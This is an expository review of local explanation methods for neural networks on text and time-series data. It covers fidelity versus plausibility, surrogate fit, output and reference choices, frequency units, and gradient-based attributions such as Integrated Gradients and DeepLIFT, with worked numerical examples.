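# Local explanations of neural networks for text and time-series data: methods, fidelity problems and trust

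## Local explanations of text and time-series models

A local explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input. The models discussed here are neural networks, which are layered chains of simple numerical operations whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set by training on examples. Anyone with full access to a network can write out every operation for a given input, but the result would be of no use to a human reader, as Camburu points out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020). A local explanation instead gives the reader something readable, usually a score for each part of the input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the widely used method LIME, describes the task as presenting text or pictures that give a qualitative understanding of how the components of an input relate to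 the prediction.

A sentiment classifier is a model that rates how favourable a text is. In Camburu's example, such a model gives the sentence "The movie was very good." 4 stars out of 5. One explanation assigns "good" a score of 3 and "very" a score of 1, which add up to the 4 stars. Another form of explanation names "very" and "good" as a set, without weighing them against each other.

An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity from electrodes at several places on the body. Each place yields one curve, or channel. Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026), in *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, show a case of right bundle branch block, a delay in the signal to the right side of the heart, which leaves characteristic patterns in the channels V1 and V6. A network might receive one second of those two channels, with 100 measurements in each,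 and output a high probability of the condition. An explanation could then consist of 200 scores, one for each measurement, drawn as colour over the two curves. If the scores highlight the features a cardiologist would pick out, the colour will lie on a late upward stroke in V1 and a broad dip in V6 at about the same moment.

A set of scores like these is called an attribution, and each piece of input that receives a score is called an input unit. Here, the input units are the words in the text and the individual measurements in the time series.

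### How text and series reach a network

A neural network computes only with numbers, so software must first convert text into them. It splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each token then becomes an embedding vector, a list of numbers that the network has learned to associate with it. If each vector has 300 numbers, the sentence "The movie was very good." becomes a table of 300 columns and 6 rows, one for each word and one for the full stop. A single cell means nothing to a reader, so an explanation has to treat each row as a unit. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore distinguish the representation a classifier uses from the one an explanation uses. For text, the latter can be a list of ones and zeros that marks each word as present or absent.

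A time series already consists of numbers. *Local Explanation Methods for Time Series Classification Models* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an ordered set of $m$ observations with $d$ dimensions, which makes it a table with $m$ rows and $d$ columns. The heart recording has 100 rows, one per time step, and 2 columns, one per channel. Every cell is a measurement with a unit, and an explanation can score cells, rows, columns or segments of neighbouring rows.

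Three types of network process such tables. A recurrent network reads the rows in order and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that serves as its memory. At step $t$ it computes the new state $h_t$ from the previous state $h_{t-1}$ and the current row $x_t$, so an early word or measurement can affect the final output only through the states that follow it. A convolutional network slides small filters along the table. Each filter covers a few consecutive rows and gives a high value where the data match its pattern, and later layers combine these values into larger patterns. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data* (Rojat, Puget and colleagues, 2021) describes both types as standard tools for time series.

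Most current language models are based on the transformer, which has no step-by-step memory of this kind. Each layer holds one vector per token. For each token, a mechanism called attention computes weights over the tokens available to it and mixes their vectors in those proportions. The weights resemble an explanation because there is one number per token, but researchers dispute whether they are one, as a later section discusses.

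### Local and global, specific and agnostic

A global explanation describes the model as a whole. One method is to train a small decision tree to imitate the network on all inputs. Camburu doubts that an interpretable model can capture every irregularity of a highly non-linear one, so the tree's explanation of a single case may be wrong. A feature's importance can also differ between the model as a whole and a single case. For example, "dull" may weigh heavily in a film-review classifier overall but count for little in a review that contains "never dull". Ribeiro and colleagues instead build a global picture of the model from a small, varied selection of local explanations.

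Methods also differ in what they need to know about the network. A model-agnostic method uses only inputs and outputs. It alters the sentence or recording and measures how the output changes. A model-specific method uses the network's internals, such as its layers, hidden states or gradients (a gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one number changes slightly). Access to the internals can make a better explanation possible but does not guarantee one. Agnostic methods work on commercial models available only through an interface, and on new types of network without adaptation. Camburu considers their explanations potentially less accurate, because a method confined to inputs and outputs can infer correlations that do not reflect the network's true inner workings. Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas (2021), in *LioNets*, argue similarly that ignoring the structure of an available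 network wastes useful knowledge. They also concede that many model-specific methods depend on assumptions about the architecture. Grad-CAM, for instance, applies only to convolutional networks.

Explanations also differ in form. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write an attribution as a vector $\phi(f,x)$ that distributes credit or blame for the output of the model $f$ among the parts of the input $x$, such as the words of a sentence. Schlegel and Seidl (2026), in *What-If Explanations Over Time*, define a counterfactual as an altered input $x'$ that yields a different output while staying as close to $x$ as possible. In their example, a model labels a heart-rate series "at risk" but would have output "normal" if a spike had been slightly lower. For the film sentence, changing the text to "The movie was very dull." would be enough to change the output.

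Both forms of explanation describe the model, but they are easily mistaken for claims about the patient. Sarpong and Commey call this confusion a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes domains, because most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and these are causal effects only under assumptions that authors rarely state. An explanation can show that a lower spike in the data would change the label, but not whether a drug that lowers the spike would reduce the patient's risk.

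### Fidelity and plausibility

An explanation has fidelity to the extent that it reflects what drove the model's output, and plausibility to the extent that people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call fidelity "faithfulness" and insist on distinguishing it from plausibility because either can occur without the other. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here.

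An explanation's usefulness does not show that it is faithful to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the classifier when content words were highlighted, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its output.

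The reverse case, an explanation that looks wrong but is right about the model, occurs in real data. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier (a support vector machine, not a neural network) to tell newsgroup messages about atheism from those about Christianity. For one message, their method put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so a classifier could easily learn to rely on it. An explanation with more sensible words would have hidden this defect.

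Nobody can directly observe what drove a model's output and compare an explanation with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore treats every test of faithfulness as a proxy with its own assumptions, and the conclusions can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend judging faithfulness by degree, since any explanation simplifies and so loses some detail.

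Even when we know exactly how a model works, there may be more than one correct explanation of its output. Camburu shows this with a toy program for scoring reviews. The program checks the text for three phrases in order and returns the score for the first one it finds: 0.9 for "very good", 0.7 for "nice" and 0.6 for "good". If it finds none of them, it returns 0. For "The movie was good, it was actually nice." the output is 0.7. One explanation is that "nice" alone produced this score, because the program stopped before checking for "good". Another is that "good" also matters, because without "nice" it would have kept the score at 0.6.

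The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, follows the second view. It averages what each word adds over all the orders in which the words can be added. "Nice" adds 0.7 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes after "good", so its value is 0.4. "Good" adds 0.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after "nice", so its value is 0.3. Two explanations can disagree while both are correct about the program, so to test fidelity fairly, one has to state which question the explanation was meant to answer.

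### Fidelity and surrogate fit

The word "fidelity" has a second use in the literature, and the two are easy to confuse. Some methods, LIME among them, fit a simple model, the surrogate, to imitate the network on a neighbourhood, a set of altered versions of the input. The surrogate's weights then serve as the explanation. Many papers use "fidelity" for the closeness of the imitation, for which the term here is surrogate fit. Mollas and colleagues give a formula for it, where $f$ is the network, $g$ the surrogate and $D'$ the neighbourhood:

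$$\text{fit}(f,g,D') = 1-\frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D'|}\left|g(x_i)-f(x_i)\right|$$

Suppose the network outputs 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 for three altered versions of a sentence, and the surrogate outputs 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The average gap is about 0.07, so the fit is about 0.93.

A high value shows that the surrogate's outputs are similar to the network's, but not that it produces them for the same reasons. Suppose every altered version of the film sentence either keeps "very good" whole or drops both words. A surrogate with all its weight on "very" will then match the network just as well as one with all its weight on "good", even if the network responds only to "good". *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines open language models as stand-ins for closed ones and similarly finds that agreement in predictions does not imply agreement in attributions. Those stand-ins are full language models, so the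 result does not directly test small local surrogates.

The meaning of "fidelity" varies between papers and sometimes within one. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) defines it as how well an explanation approximates the model's predictions, then lists measures of faithfulness under the same heading. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) uses it to mean agreement with the mechanisms that the model used. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mainly use the term "correctness" and treat "faithfulness" and "fidelity" as synonyms. "Faithfulness" is ambiguous too, since *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, uses "Output Faithfulness" for a comparison between the outputs of a surrogate and those of the model. Readers therefore need to check what was compared when a paper reports a result such as 95% fidelity.

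Surrogate fit also does not measure how good the network is. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to networks that predict numerical quantities. Several surrogates that closely fit their networks predicted the real data worse than a linear model trained directly on those data.

### Trust and reliance

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction, which means believing an individual output enough to act on it, from trusting a model, which means expecting it to behave reasonably once deployed. The newsgroup classifier shows that the first kind of trust can be justified when the second is not. It was right on 94% of held-out messages from the same collection, so a user who trusted a single prediction there would usually have been right. On a new set of web pages about the same two subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3%. Ribeiro and colleagues then had a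 second version trained after many words that would not generalize were removed by hand. Accuracy fell to 88.6% on the old messages but rose to 69.0% on the new pages.

A single local explanation is most directly relevant to the first sense. It can give reason to doubt the model, as the header words did, but one sensible-looking explanation is weak evidence that the model will behave well elsewhere.

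Trust in either sense is a belief, whereas reliance is the act of following the model's output. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, argue that researchers should distinguish the two, measuring trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing behaviour. A doctor may distrust a program and still follow it at the end of a long shift, since workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task all influence reliance. Reliance is warranted when the output is right, so an explanation that makes people follow a model more often, whether its outputs are right or wrong, increases reliance without making it better founded.

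### Reading a sentence and reading a curve

The header words were easy to recognize as irrelevant because any reader of English knows that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. Irrelevant parts of a time series are rarely so easy to recognize. Rojat and colleagues observe that people understand a photograph or a text at once but are not used to seeing even familiar things, such as sound, plotted as a signal over time. *INSIGHTS* (2026), a study of how people understand forecasting models for time series, began by teaching its participants to read the plots, even though they were students of technical subjects.

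Peter and colleagues trained a network to tell female from male speakers by recordings of the spoken word "nine", and it classified every test recording correctly. The explanation, drawn over the sound wave, was a scatter of marks on peaks and troughs. The marks may have been perfectly accurate, but a reader could not tell and could conclude almost nothing from them. When the same method scored frequencies instead of moments in time, the highest scores fell within the typical pitch range of a woman's or a man's voice. They show one recording of each, which is enough to show that the frequency scores are easier to read.

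Experts can read some time series. A cardiologist knows what leads V1 and V6 should look like in a bundle branch block and would object if an explanation highlighted a flat stretch between beats. Most people would not, and many industrial or financial series have no established set of recognisable shapes. Baer and colleagues chose artificial time series for their experiment so that participants could not use intuition or prior knowledge to make up for a poor explanation.

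A reader who sees "good" highlighted in a favourable review will find the explanation plausible, because a person would give the same reason, and may not ask whether the network used the word. Readers can at least notice a strange reason in text, but for most time series, a heatmap shifted by thirty time steps looks as convincing as the correct one.

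## Choosing the output, input units and reference value

A reader who cannot judge a heatmap by eye at least needs to know what its numbers measure. That depends on three choices the user makes before running any method, often by accepting the software's defaults: which output to explain, which pieces of the input to score, and which value represents a missing piece. Changing any of them can change the attribution even if the model, input and method stay the same.

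### The output

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k}}$$

An attribution can explain the probability $p_c$, the raw score $z_c$ (the logit), or the difference between two classes' raw scores. Suppose a film-review classifier gives a review a raw score of 6 for "favourable" and 0 for "unfavourable", and deleting the word "good" lowers the favourable score by 2. "Good" then contributes 2 to the raw score but only about 0.016 to the probability, which falls from 0.998 to 0.982. If the raw scores were 6 and 5, the same loss of 2 would lower the probability from 0.73 to 0.27. Users see and act on the probability, but when a model is very confident, it may seem that no single word affects it.

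The raw score ignores the competing classes. If "film" adds 1 to both scores, it contributes 1 to the favourable score and nothing to the choice between the two. The difference $z_a-z_b$ cancels such shared contributions, so attributing it explains why the model favours $a$ over $b$. With more than two classes, the explanation depends on which class is chosen as $b$. A broad main wave in an electrocardiogram occurs in both right and left bundle branch block, so it can count heavily for right bundle branch block against a normal heartbeat but hardly at all against left bundle branch block. Sarpong and Commey take the raw score as their standard target and ask every study to report its target, though they do not measure how much the choice matters in practice.

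A forecasting model has many outputs, one for each future step in each channel. An attribution explains a single number, so the user must either explain each output separately or combine them first, and combining them can hide effects. If a surge in electricity demand raises the forecast for the next hour by 3 units and lowers the forecast for tomorrow morning by 3, its attribution for the average of the two forecasts is zero.

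Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, explained two steps of one forecast separately. They had TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model, continue a series that combined a rising trend with a repeating seasonal pattern. For the next step, the attribution gave 7.5 units to the trend and −1.96 to the season, close to the true components, and the forecast was off by 0.2. At a later step the error was 2.14. Most of it came from the trend, which the model underestimated by 21%, while the seasonal contribution was off by about 5%. This is a single series, but explaining the average forecast would have made it harder to see where the model went wrong.

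Some methods are meant to explain each forecast step separately, but part of the difference between their explanations comes from the method itself. *NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) measures how far a model's internal representation moves each time the input window slides forward by one step, and turns these movements into a table of past steps against future steps. To test the method, Li et al. replaced the highest-ranked past steps with the dataset's mean and counted how often the forecast changed clearly more than after control replacements. On weather data this happened for 96.3% of future steps, against 64.8% for TimeSHAP, the best of the existing methods they compared. On influenza data, Integrated Gradients did better than NVExplain (76.1% against 67.1%).

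However, the movements are the same for every future step, and only their preset weight, $e^{-a/s_h}$, varies. Here $a$ is the age of a movement, and $s_h$ grows with the distance $h$ of the future step. The table therefore cannot show whether a model uses yesterday's value for one future step and last week's for another.

### Words, segments and channels

A tokenizer may split "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", but most readers want a score for the whole word. If the scores are additive, software can sum them to get one. For example, scores of 0.3, −0.9 and 0.1 give −0.5. If the software took absolute values first, as is common for heatmaps, the total would be 1.3 and would not show whether the word raised or lowered the model's output.

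Phrases are harder to score than single words because words change each other's meaning. Suppose a model scores a review containing "not bad" at 0.7. The score is 0.1 without "not", 0.4 without "bad" and 0.5 without either. Removing "not" therefore lowers the score by 0.6 and removing "bad" lowers it by 0.3, but removing both lowers it by only 0.2. Adding the two words' contributions would give 0.9, so the method has to score the phrase as a unit. Somebody must also choose which phrases to score, since a sentence of 20 words contains 210 unbroken sequences of one or more words.

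Neighbouring measurements on a smooth time series carry nearly the same information, so removing a single measurement may change the output little even when the wave they form determines it. Using segments as units avoids this problem, but a boundary may cut through the wave. (Shapley values can also use segments as units, as a later section explains.) A score for a whole channel is easy to read but doesn't show when the important event occurred.

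A channel may not be a natural unit either. Each electrode in an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, picks up a mixture of brain signals, muscle movements and electrical noise. Kechris and colleagues used independent component analysis to separate this mixture into statistically independent sources, then scored each source's importance to a seizure detector's prediction. When they kept only the highest-scoring source, the predicted probability of a seizure changed by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.44 when they kept only a random source.

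### Frequency bands

Some patterns, such as the frequency of a wave, have no location in time. Frequency is the number of cycles per second, measured in hertz (Hz). A single measurement cannot show it, because a 1 Hz wave and a 4 Hz wave can have the same value at a given moment. *FreqLens* (2026), which proposes a frequency-based method for forecasting models, also notes that scores for individual time steps cannot directly identify periodic patterns.

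Kechris and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a small convolutional network they built by hand so that they knew how it worked. One filter let through waves slower than 2.5 Hz, the other let through faster ones, and the strength of each filter's output gave the score for its class. They explained the network with Integrated Gradients, which the next section describes. When they scored time points, highlights appeared at regular intervals along the wave, but it was unclear how these had led to the output. When they scored frequencies, the slow wave had a single important component at 1 Hz and the fast wave had one at 4 Hz, which matched the design.

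An explanation method can score frequencies without a new network. The Fourier transform $T$ rewrites a series $x$ as a set of waves $z=T(x)$, and its inverse rebuilds the series. The function $f(T^{-1}(z))$ therefore gives the same output as $f(x)$ but takes waves as inputs, so the method can score the waves. Each wave runs through the whole series, so these scores do not show when a frequency mattered. The short-time Fourier transform restores some of that information by analysing one short window at a time, producing a grid in which each cell is a frequency band during a brief period. Shorter windows locate events better in time but separate frequencies less well. At 100 measurements per second, a window of 16 measurements covers 0.16 seconds and spaces its frequencies 6.25 Hz apart.

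*Time is Not Enough* (Chung, Jo and colleagues, 2024) used these cells as input units in a framework called SpectralX. SpectralX alters random cells, converts the grid back into an ordinary series, runs the unchanged classifier on it and records how the class probability changes. It can be used with LIME and other methods that alter the input. The artificial test data show why using these cells might help. One class had slow waves in the first 16 steps and fast waves in the last 16, while another had the reverse. A heatmap over time would highlight the same stretches for both.

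Chung and colleagues removed the highest-ranked unit and measured the average fall in class probability on nine public datasets, with three types of classifier. Moving from time segments to time-frequency cells increased the fall from 0.139 to 0.146 for LIME and from 0.135 to 0.143 for RISE, which scores units by masking them at random. The fall decreased from 0.131 to 0.128 for KernelSHAP, an approximation of Shapley values. These differences do not establish an advantage, given standard deviations between 0.02 and 0.06. Chung and colleagues reasonably point out that removing a cell takes out only one frequency band of a segment, so matching the effect of removing the whole segment counts in the cells' favour. They also report that rankings were more stable under noise in the time-frequency version, but they added the noise to the raw series for one version and to the grid for the other,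 so the disturbances were not equivalent.

Their study with twenty graduate students does not settle the matter, because all the explanations in it used time-frequency cells. The students ranked a new method by Chung and colleagues first most often, in 46.6% of rankings. That method looks for features typical of a class, and its inventors acknowledge that it does not explain individual samples in detail.

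Later work has mostly changed how a method finds the important frequencies. Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues (2026) introduce XACT in *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*. They report that one earlier method, FreqRISE, tries thousands of random masks and often gives noisy results, while another, FLEXtime, learns which frequency bands to keep but cannot show when they matter. XACT learns a value between 0 and 1 for every time-frequency cell, suppressing as many cells as it can while preserving the prediction. They tested it on artificial telephone keypad tones, in which two frequencies identify each key, mixed with up to four irrelevant frequencies. On average, 97% of the two highest-ranked cells were correct for XACT, 93% for FreqRISE and 84% for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network's layers.

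On recordings of spoken digits and of brain activity during sleep, no method was best on every measure. FreqRISE did best when Frehr and colleagues gave the classifier only the cells that each method ranked highest. For the sleep data, the classifier's average probability for the true class quickly reached 0.95, although the classifier is right only 80% of the time. Frehr and colleagues caution against taking such scores at face value, since FreqRISE selects cells by a criterion very similar to the one the test uses.

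The clearest gain from frequency units comes from a model that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. Kechris and colleagues found that deleting the top 3% of frequency components changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for the top 3% of time points. A pulse is concentrated in a few frequencies but spread over the whole recording, so part of this gap arises because frequency units are more compact, not because their ranking is more accurate. The explanations were still informative. In a recording with an error of about 1 beat per minute, the scores were concentrated at the heart's frequency and its double. In another, with an error of 27, they were concentrated at frequencies unrelated to the heart.

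Time scores are still useful when frequency scores are available. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) shows that explanations of the same model in time and in frequency can differ. It tests for this with the uncertainty principle, under which a signal cannot be both very brief and confined to a very narrow range of frequencies. If one attribution covers only a few moments and the other only a few frequencies, they cannot represent the same pattern. Kechris and colleagues add that a poorly chosen transform can produce an explanation that looks clean but is misleading.

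### The reference value

Any contribution is a difference from something. Take a model that adds 0.02 to a risk score for each heartbeat per minute, and a patient whose heart rate is 120. With a reference value of $x'$, the channel's contribution is

$$\phi = 0.02\,(120-x')$$

The heart-rate channel contributes 2.4 against a reference of zero, 0.8 against the patient's own mean of 80, and 0 against 120. The 2.4 is everything the channel adds to the score, but as a comparison between patients, it compares this patient with someone whose heart has stopped. A doctor can read the 0.8 as the amount by which the present rate raises the score above the patient's usual level. If the rate was 120 an hour ago, the 0 means that this channel has not changed the score since then. The reference can even change the sign, since a rate of 60 would contribute 1.2 against zero and −0.4 against 80.

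When inputs interact, the reference also affects how much credit each one gets. Sarpong and Commey use the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ with both inputs equal to 1. With a reference of $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients gives each input ½. With a reference of $(1,0)$, it gives the first input 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from its reference.

Zero is the most common default reference value, but its meaning depends on how the software prepared the data. If the software subtracted each channel's mean, zero is an average value. In text, a vector of zeros does not correspond to any word. Some language models are trained to fill gaps marked by a special mask token, so that token is a natural way to represent a missing word for them, but it is an unfamiliar input for models trained without it. A mean can be just as artificial as zero, since averaging many misaligned heartbeats gives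 a nearly flat line. Random noise produces different scores on each draw, so a study has to average over many draws. White noise also contains every frequency, so it represents absence poorly when the model detects frequencies.

A generated replacement is meant to look like real data. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) describes two methods, FIT and WinIT, that use a second model to draw a plausible value for the missing measurement based on the others. Dynamask uses a local moving average instead. The argument for such replacements is that unrealistic ones can give different scores to models that behave identically on real data. Suppose two sensors always show the same value. Model A outputs $x_2$, and model B outputs $x_2+(x_2-x_1)$. If both sensors read 3, both models output 3. Setting $x_1$ to zero leaves A at 3 but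 moves B to 6, so $x_1$ contributes 0 to A and −3 to B. In the paper's version of this test, all eight methods tested, including Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP, gave $x_1$ a non-zero score for the equivalent of model B.

The paper counts this as a failure, arguing that models with the same outputs on all real data should receive the same attribution. That standard is right for someone asking how the model behaves on such data, but an engineer worried about a faulty sensor would want to know that B reacts to $x_1$, and a generated replacement would conceal this. Even if a model reads only $x_1$, a generator can recover the missing value from $x_2$, so the output stays the same and $x_1$ scores zero. Sarpong and Commey also note that the generator is another model that someone has to validate. A later section covers the related problems that artificial references cause in tests that remove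 input.

### What a report of an attribution must state

Sarpong and Commey's checklist for additive attributions has ten items:

1. the model, its training data, the input and the exact output explained
2. the input units, any grouping of them, and any changes made for display, such as absolute values or smoothing
3. the reference value, or the distribution and number of references if there are several
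4. how the method represents an absent unit, or how it generates altered inputs
5. the path from the reference to the input, or the way the method samples combinations of units, with the number of steps or samples
6. which mathematical properties the method has and lacks, for example whether the scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the reference
7. the approximation error, the random seeds and the variation between runs
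8. the result of at least one sanity check, such as whether the attribution changes when the model's weights are randomized
9. at least one measure of fidelity and one of stability
10. the known failures that are likely in the setting

The list is a proposal, not an agreed standard. For a forecast, the first item has to include the channel and the future step. For frequency scores, the second item has to include the transform and its window length.

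The same details help when two methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking first that both explain the same output in the same units, then comparing their references and how they treat absent units, and then measuring the approximation error. The methods really disagree only if a difference remains after these checks. In the heart-rate example, "heart rate: 0.8" doesn't give enough information for the first check. "Heart rate raised the risk score by 0.8 compared with this patient's mean of 80 beats per minute" includes the output, the unit and the reference.

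## Scores from gradients

The 0.8 in the heart-rate example was easy to compute because the model multiplies every patient's heart rate by the same weight, 0.02. A neural network has no fixed weight for an input unit, because the effect of each number depends on the others. The nearest equivalent is the gradient at the particular input.

### Gradient and gradient times input

To compute a gradient, software first runs the network on the input, which is called a forward pass. It then works back from the output, layer by layer, multiplying the rates of change it meets. One such backward pass gives the derivative of one output with respect to every number in the input:

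$$g_i=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The plain gradient method uses $g_i$, or its absolute value, as the score. This measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the input, not how much the input contributed. In the heart-rate model, the score is 0.02 whether the rate is 60 or 120. Gradient times input takes the input's value into account by using $\phi_i=x_i\,g_i$. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that this implies a reference value of zero, even if the user never chose one. With another reference $x'$, the score becomes $(x_i-x'_i)\,g_i$.

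In text, each word has hundreds of such scores, one for each number in its embedding vector $e$. The usual way to combine them is to add them up:

$$\phi_{\text{word}}=\sum_j (e_j-e'_j)\,g_j$$

If an embedding of three numbers differs from its reference by (2, 1, −1) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.4, 0.1), the products are 1.0, −0.4 and −0.1, and their sum, 0.5, is the word's score. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the gradient vector instead, here about 0.65. The length measures the largest effect that a small change of fixed size could have, but it is never negative, so it cannot show that a word lowered the output. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) adds up the scores and then divides them by their norm. This puts scores from different sentences on one scale, but no longer in the units of the output.

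### Saturation

Both methods look only at the network's behaviour right around the input. Shrikumar and colleagues show why this can fail with a tiny network:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=1-\max(0,\;1-x_1-x_2)$$

The output rises with the sum of the inputs and stays at 1 once the sum reaches 1. The inputs could represent two favourable words, either of which is enough to bring the output to 1. At (1, 1) a small change to either input has no effect, so the gradient is zero and gradient times input gives each word a score of 0, although together they raised the output from 0 to 1. Removing one word at a time also gives each a score of 0, because $f(1,0)$ and $f(0,1)$ both equal 1.

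The opposite error occurs just above a threshold. For $f(x)=\max(0,x-10)$ and $x=10.01$, the output is 0.01 but gradient times input gives 10.01.

How often this matters depends on the network. Shrikumar and colleagues found that gradient times input did about as well as Integrated Gradients on handwritten digits, which suggests such failures are uncommon there. On simulated DNA sequences, gradient times input sometimes gave too much importance to weak matches with the pattern the network was trained to detect.

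### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, get past the flat region by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum:

1. Place $m$ evenly spaced points on the line from $x'$ to $x$.
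2. Run a forward and a backward pass at each point.
3. Average the $m$ gradients and multiply each component by $x_i-x'_i$.
4. Check that the scores add up to about $f(x)-f(x')$. If they do not, increase $m$.

In the saturation example with a reference of (0, 0), the path consists of the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$. Both derivatives are 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so their average is 0.5. Each input scores 0.5, and the total of 1 matches the change in output. With five steps, the derivative is 1 at two points and 0 at three, which gives 0.4 each and a total of 0.8. With 25 steps, the total is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a recurrent translation network.

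With a zero reference and a single step at the input, the method reduces to gradient times input. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that researchers who study network internals rediscovered this version and call it attribution patching.

### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues propose DeepLIFT, which avoids the integral by comparing two runs of the network, one on the reference and one on the input. For each internal unit, it records how much the unit's input and output each change between the runs. Under the Rescale rule, the ratio of these changes, $\Delta_{\text{out}}/\Delta_{\text{in}}$, replaces the unit's gradient. Backpropagation then proceeds as usual, multiplying these ratios and the network's weights from the output back to the input.

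In the saturation example, the quantity $1-x_1-x_2$ falls from 1 to −1 between the runs and the maximum falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is −1/−2, or 0.5. Each input again scores 0.5.

The agreement with Integrated Gradients does not always hold. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two networks that give the same output for every input:

$$\max\big(0,\;\max(0,x_1)-1-\max(0,x_2)\big)$$
$$\max\big(0,\;\max(0,x_1-1)-\max(0,x_2)\big)$$

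At (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first but 2 and −1 for the second. Sundararajan and colleagues treat this difference as a defect, which it is for a user who asks only how the output depends on the input. A user who wants to know how a particular network reached its output may expect different wiring to change the scores, although DeepLIFT's ratios are a rule for dividing credit and don't measure the wiring.

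The methods also disagree on $\min(x_1,x_2)$. At (1, 3), Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule both attribute the whole change in output to $x_1$, the smaller input. Shapley values split it equally between the two inputs, as does DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

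| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Scores at (1, 1) in the saturation example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, $m$ steps | $m+1$ | $m$ | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 2 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

For one prompt to a language model, Liu and colleagues measured 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass on a single graphics card. At that rate, Integrated Gradients would take about 2 seconds with 20 steps and 29 seconds with 300, or less if the software processes several steps at once. Each output requires its own backward passes, so explaining 24 hourly forecasts separately takes 24 times as many backward passes as explaining one.

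### Completeness

An attribution is complete if its scores add up to the change in output between the reference and the input:

$$\sum_i\phi_i=f(x)-f(x')$$

DeepLIFT's scores sum, by construction, to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline. Integrated Gradients' scores do the same when the integral is exact, so a mismatch is a sign of a poor approximation. This property also lets a reader add up the scores within a phrase or segment to get its total contribution.

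Completeness does not guarantee fidelity, because it constrains only the sum of the scores. In the saturation example, integrating the gradient along a path that raises $x_1$ from 0 to 1 before raising $x_2$ gives scores of 1 and 0. The reverse order gives 0 and 1, and the straight path gives an equal split. All three attributions are complete. A rule that always assigned the whole change in output to the first word of a sentence would also be complete, regardless of how the network used that word.

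Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight path is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. That is a good reason to prefer it, but the path may still cross inputs unlike any in the training data. The gradients there can distort the individual scores even though their total remains correct.

A method can also fall short of completeness by a known amount. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages the attributions from many references along the straight path from the original reference to the input. The shortfall equals the average output at those references minus the output at the original reference. In the saturation example, with references spread evenly along the path, each input scores 0.125 and the shortfall is 0.75.

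### Paths between words

The straight path is a particular problem for text because most points between two embeddings do not correspond to any word. The midpoint between a padding token and "good", for example, is a vector that the network was not trained on. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, propose a path whose points are still not words but are usually closer to one. Their method starts at the input word, picks a similar word as an anchor, and adjusts the anchor's embedding so that every coordinate moves steadily towards the reference. The adjusted vector becomes the next point on the path, and the search continues from the anchor.

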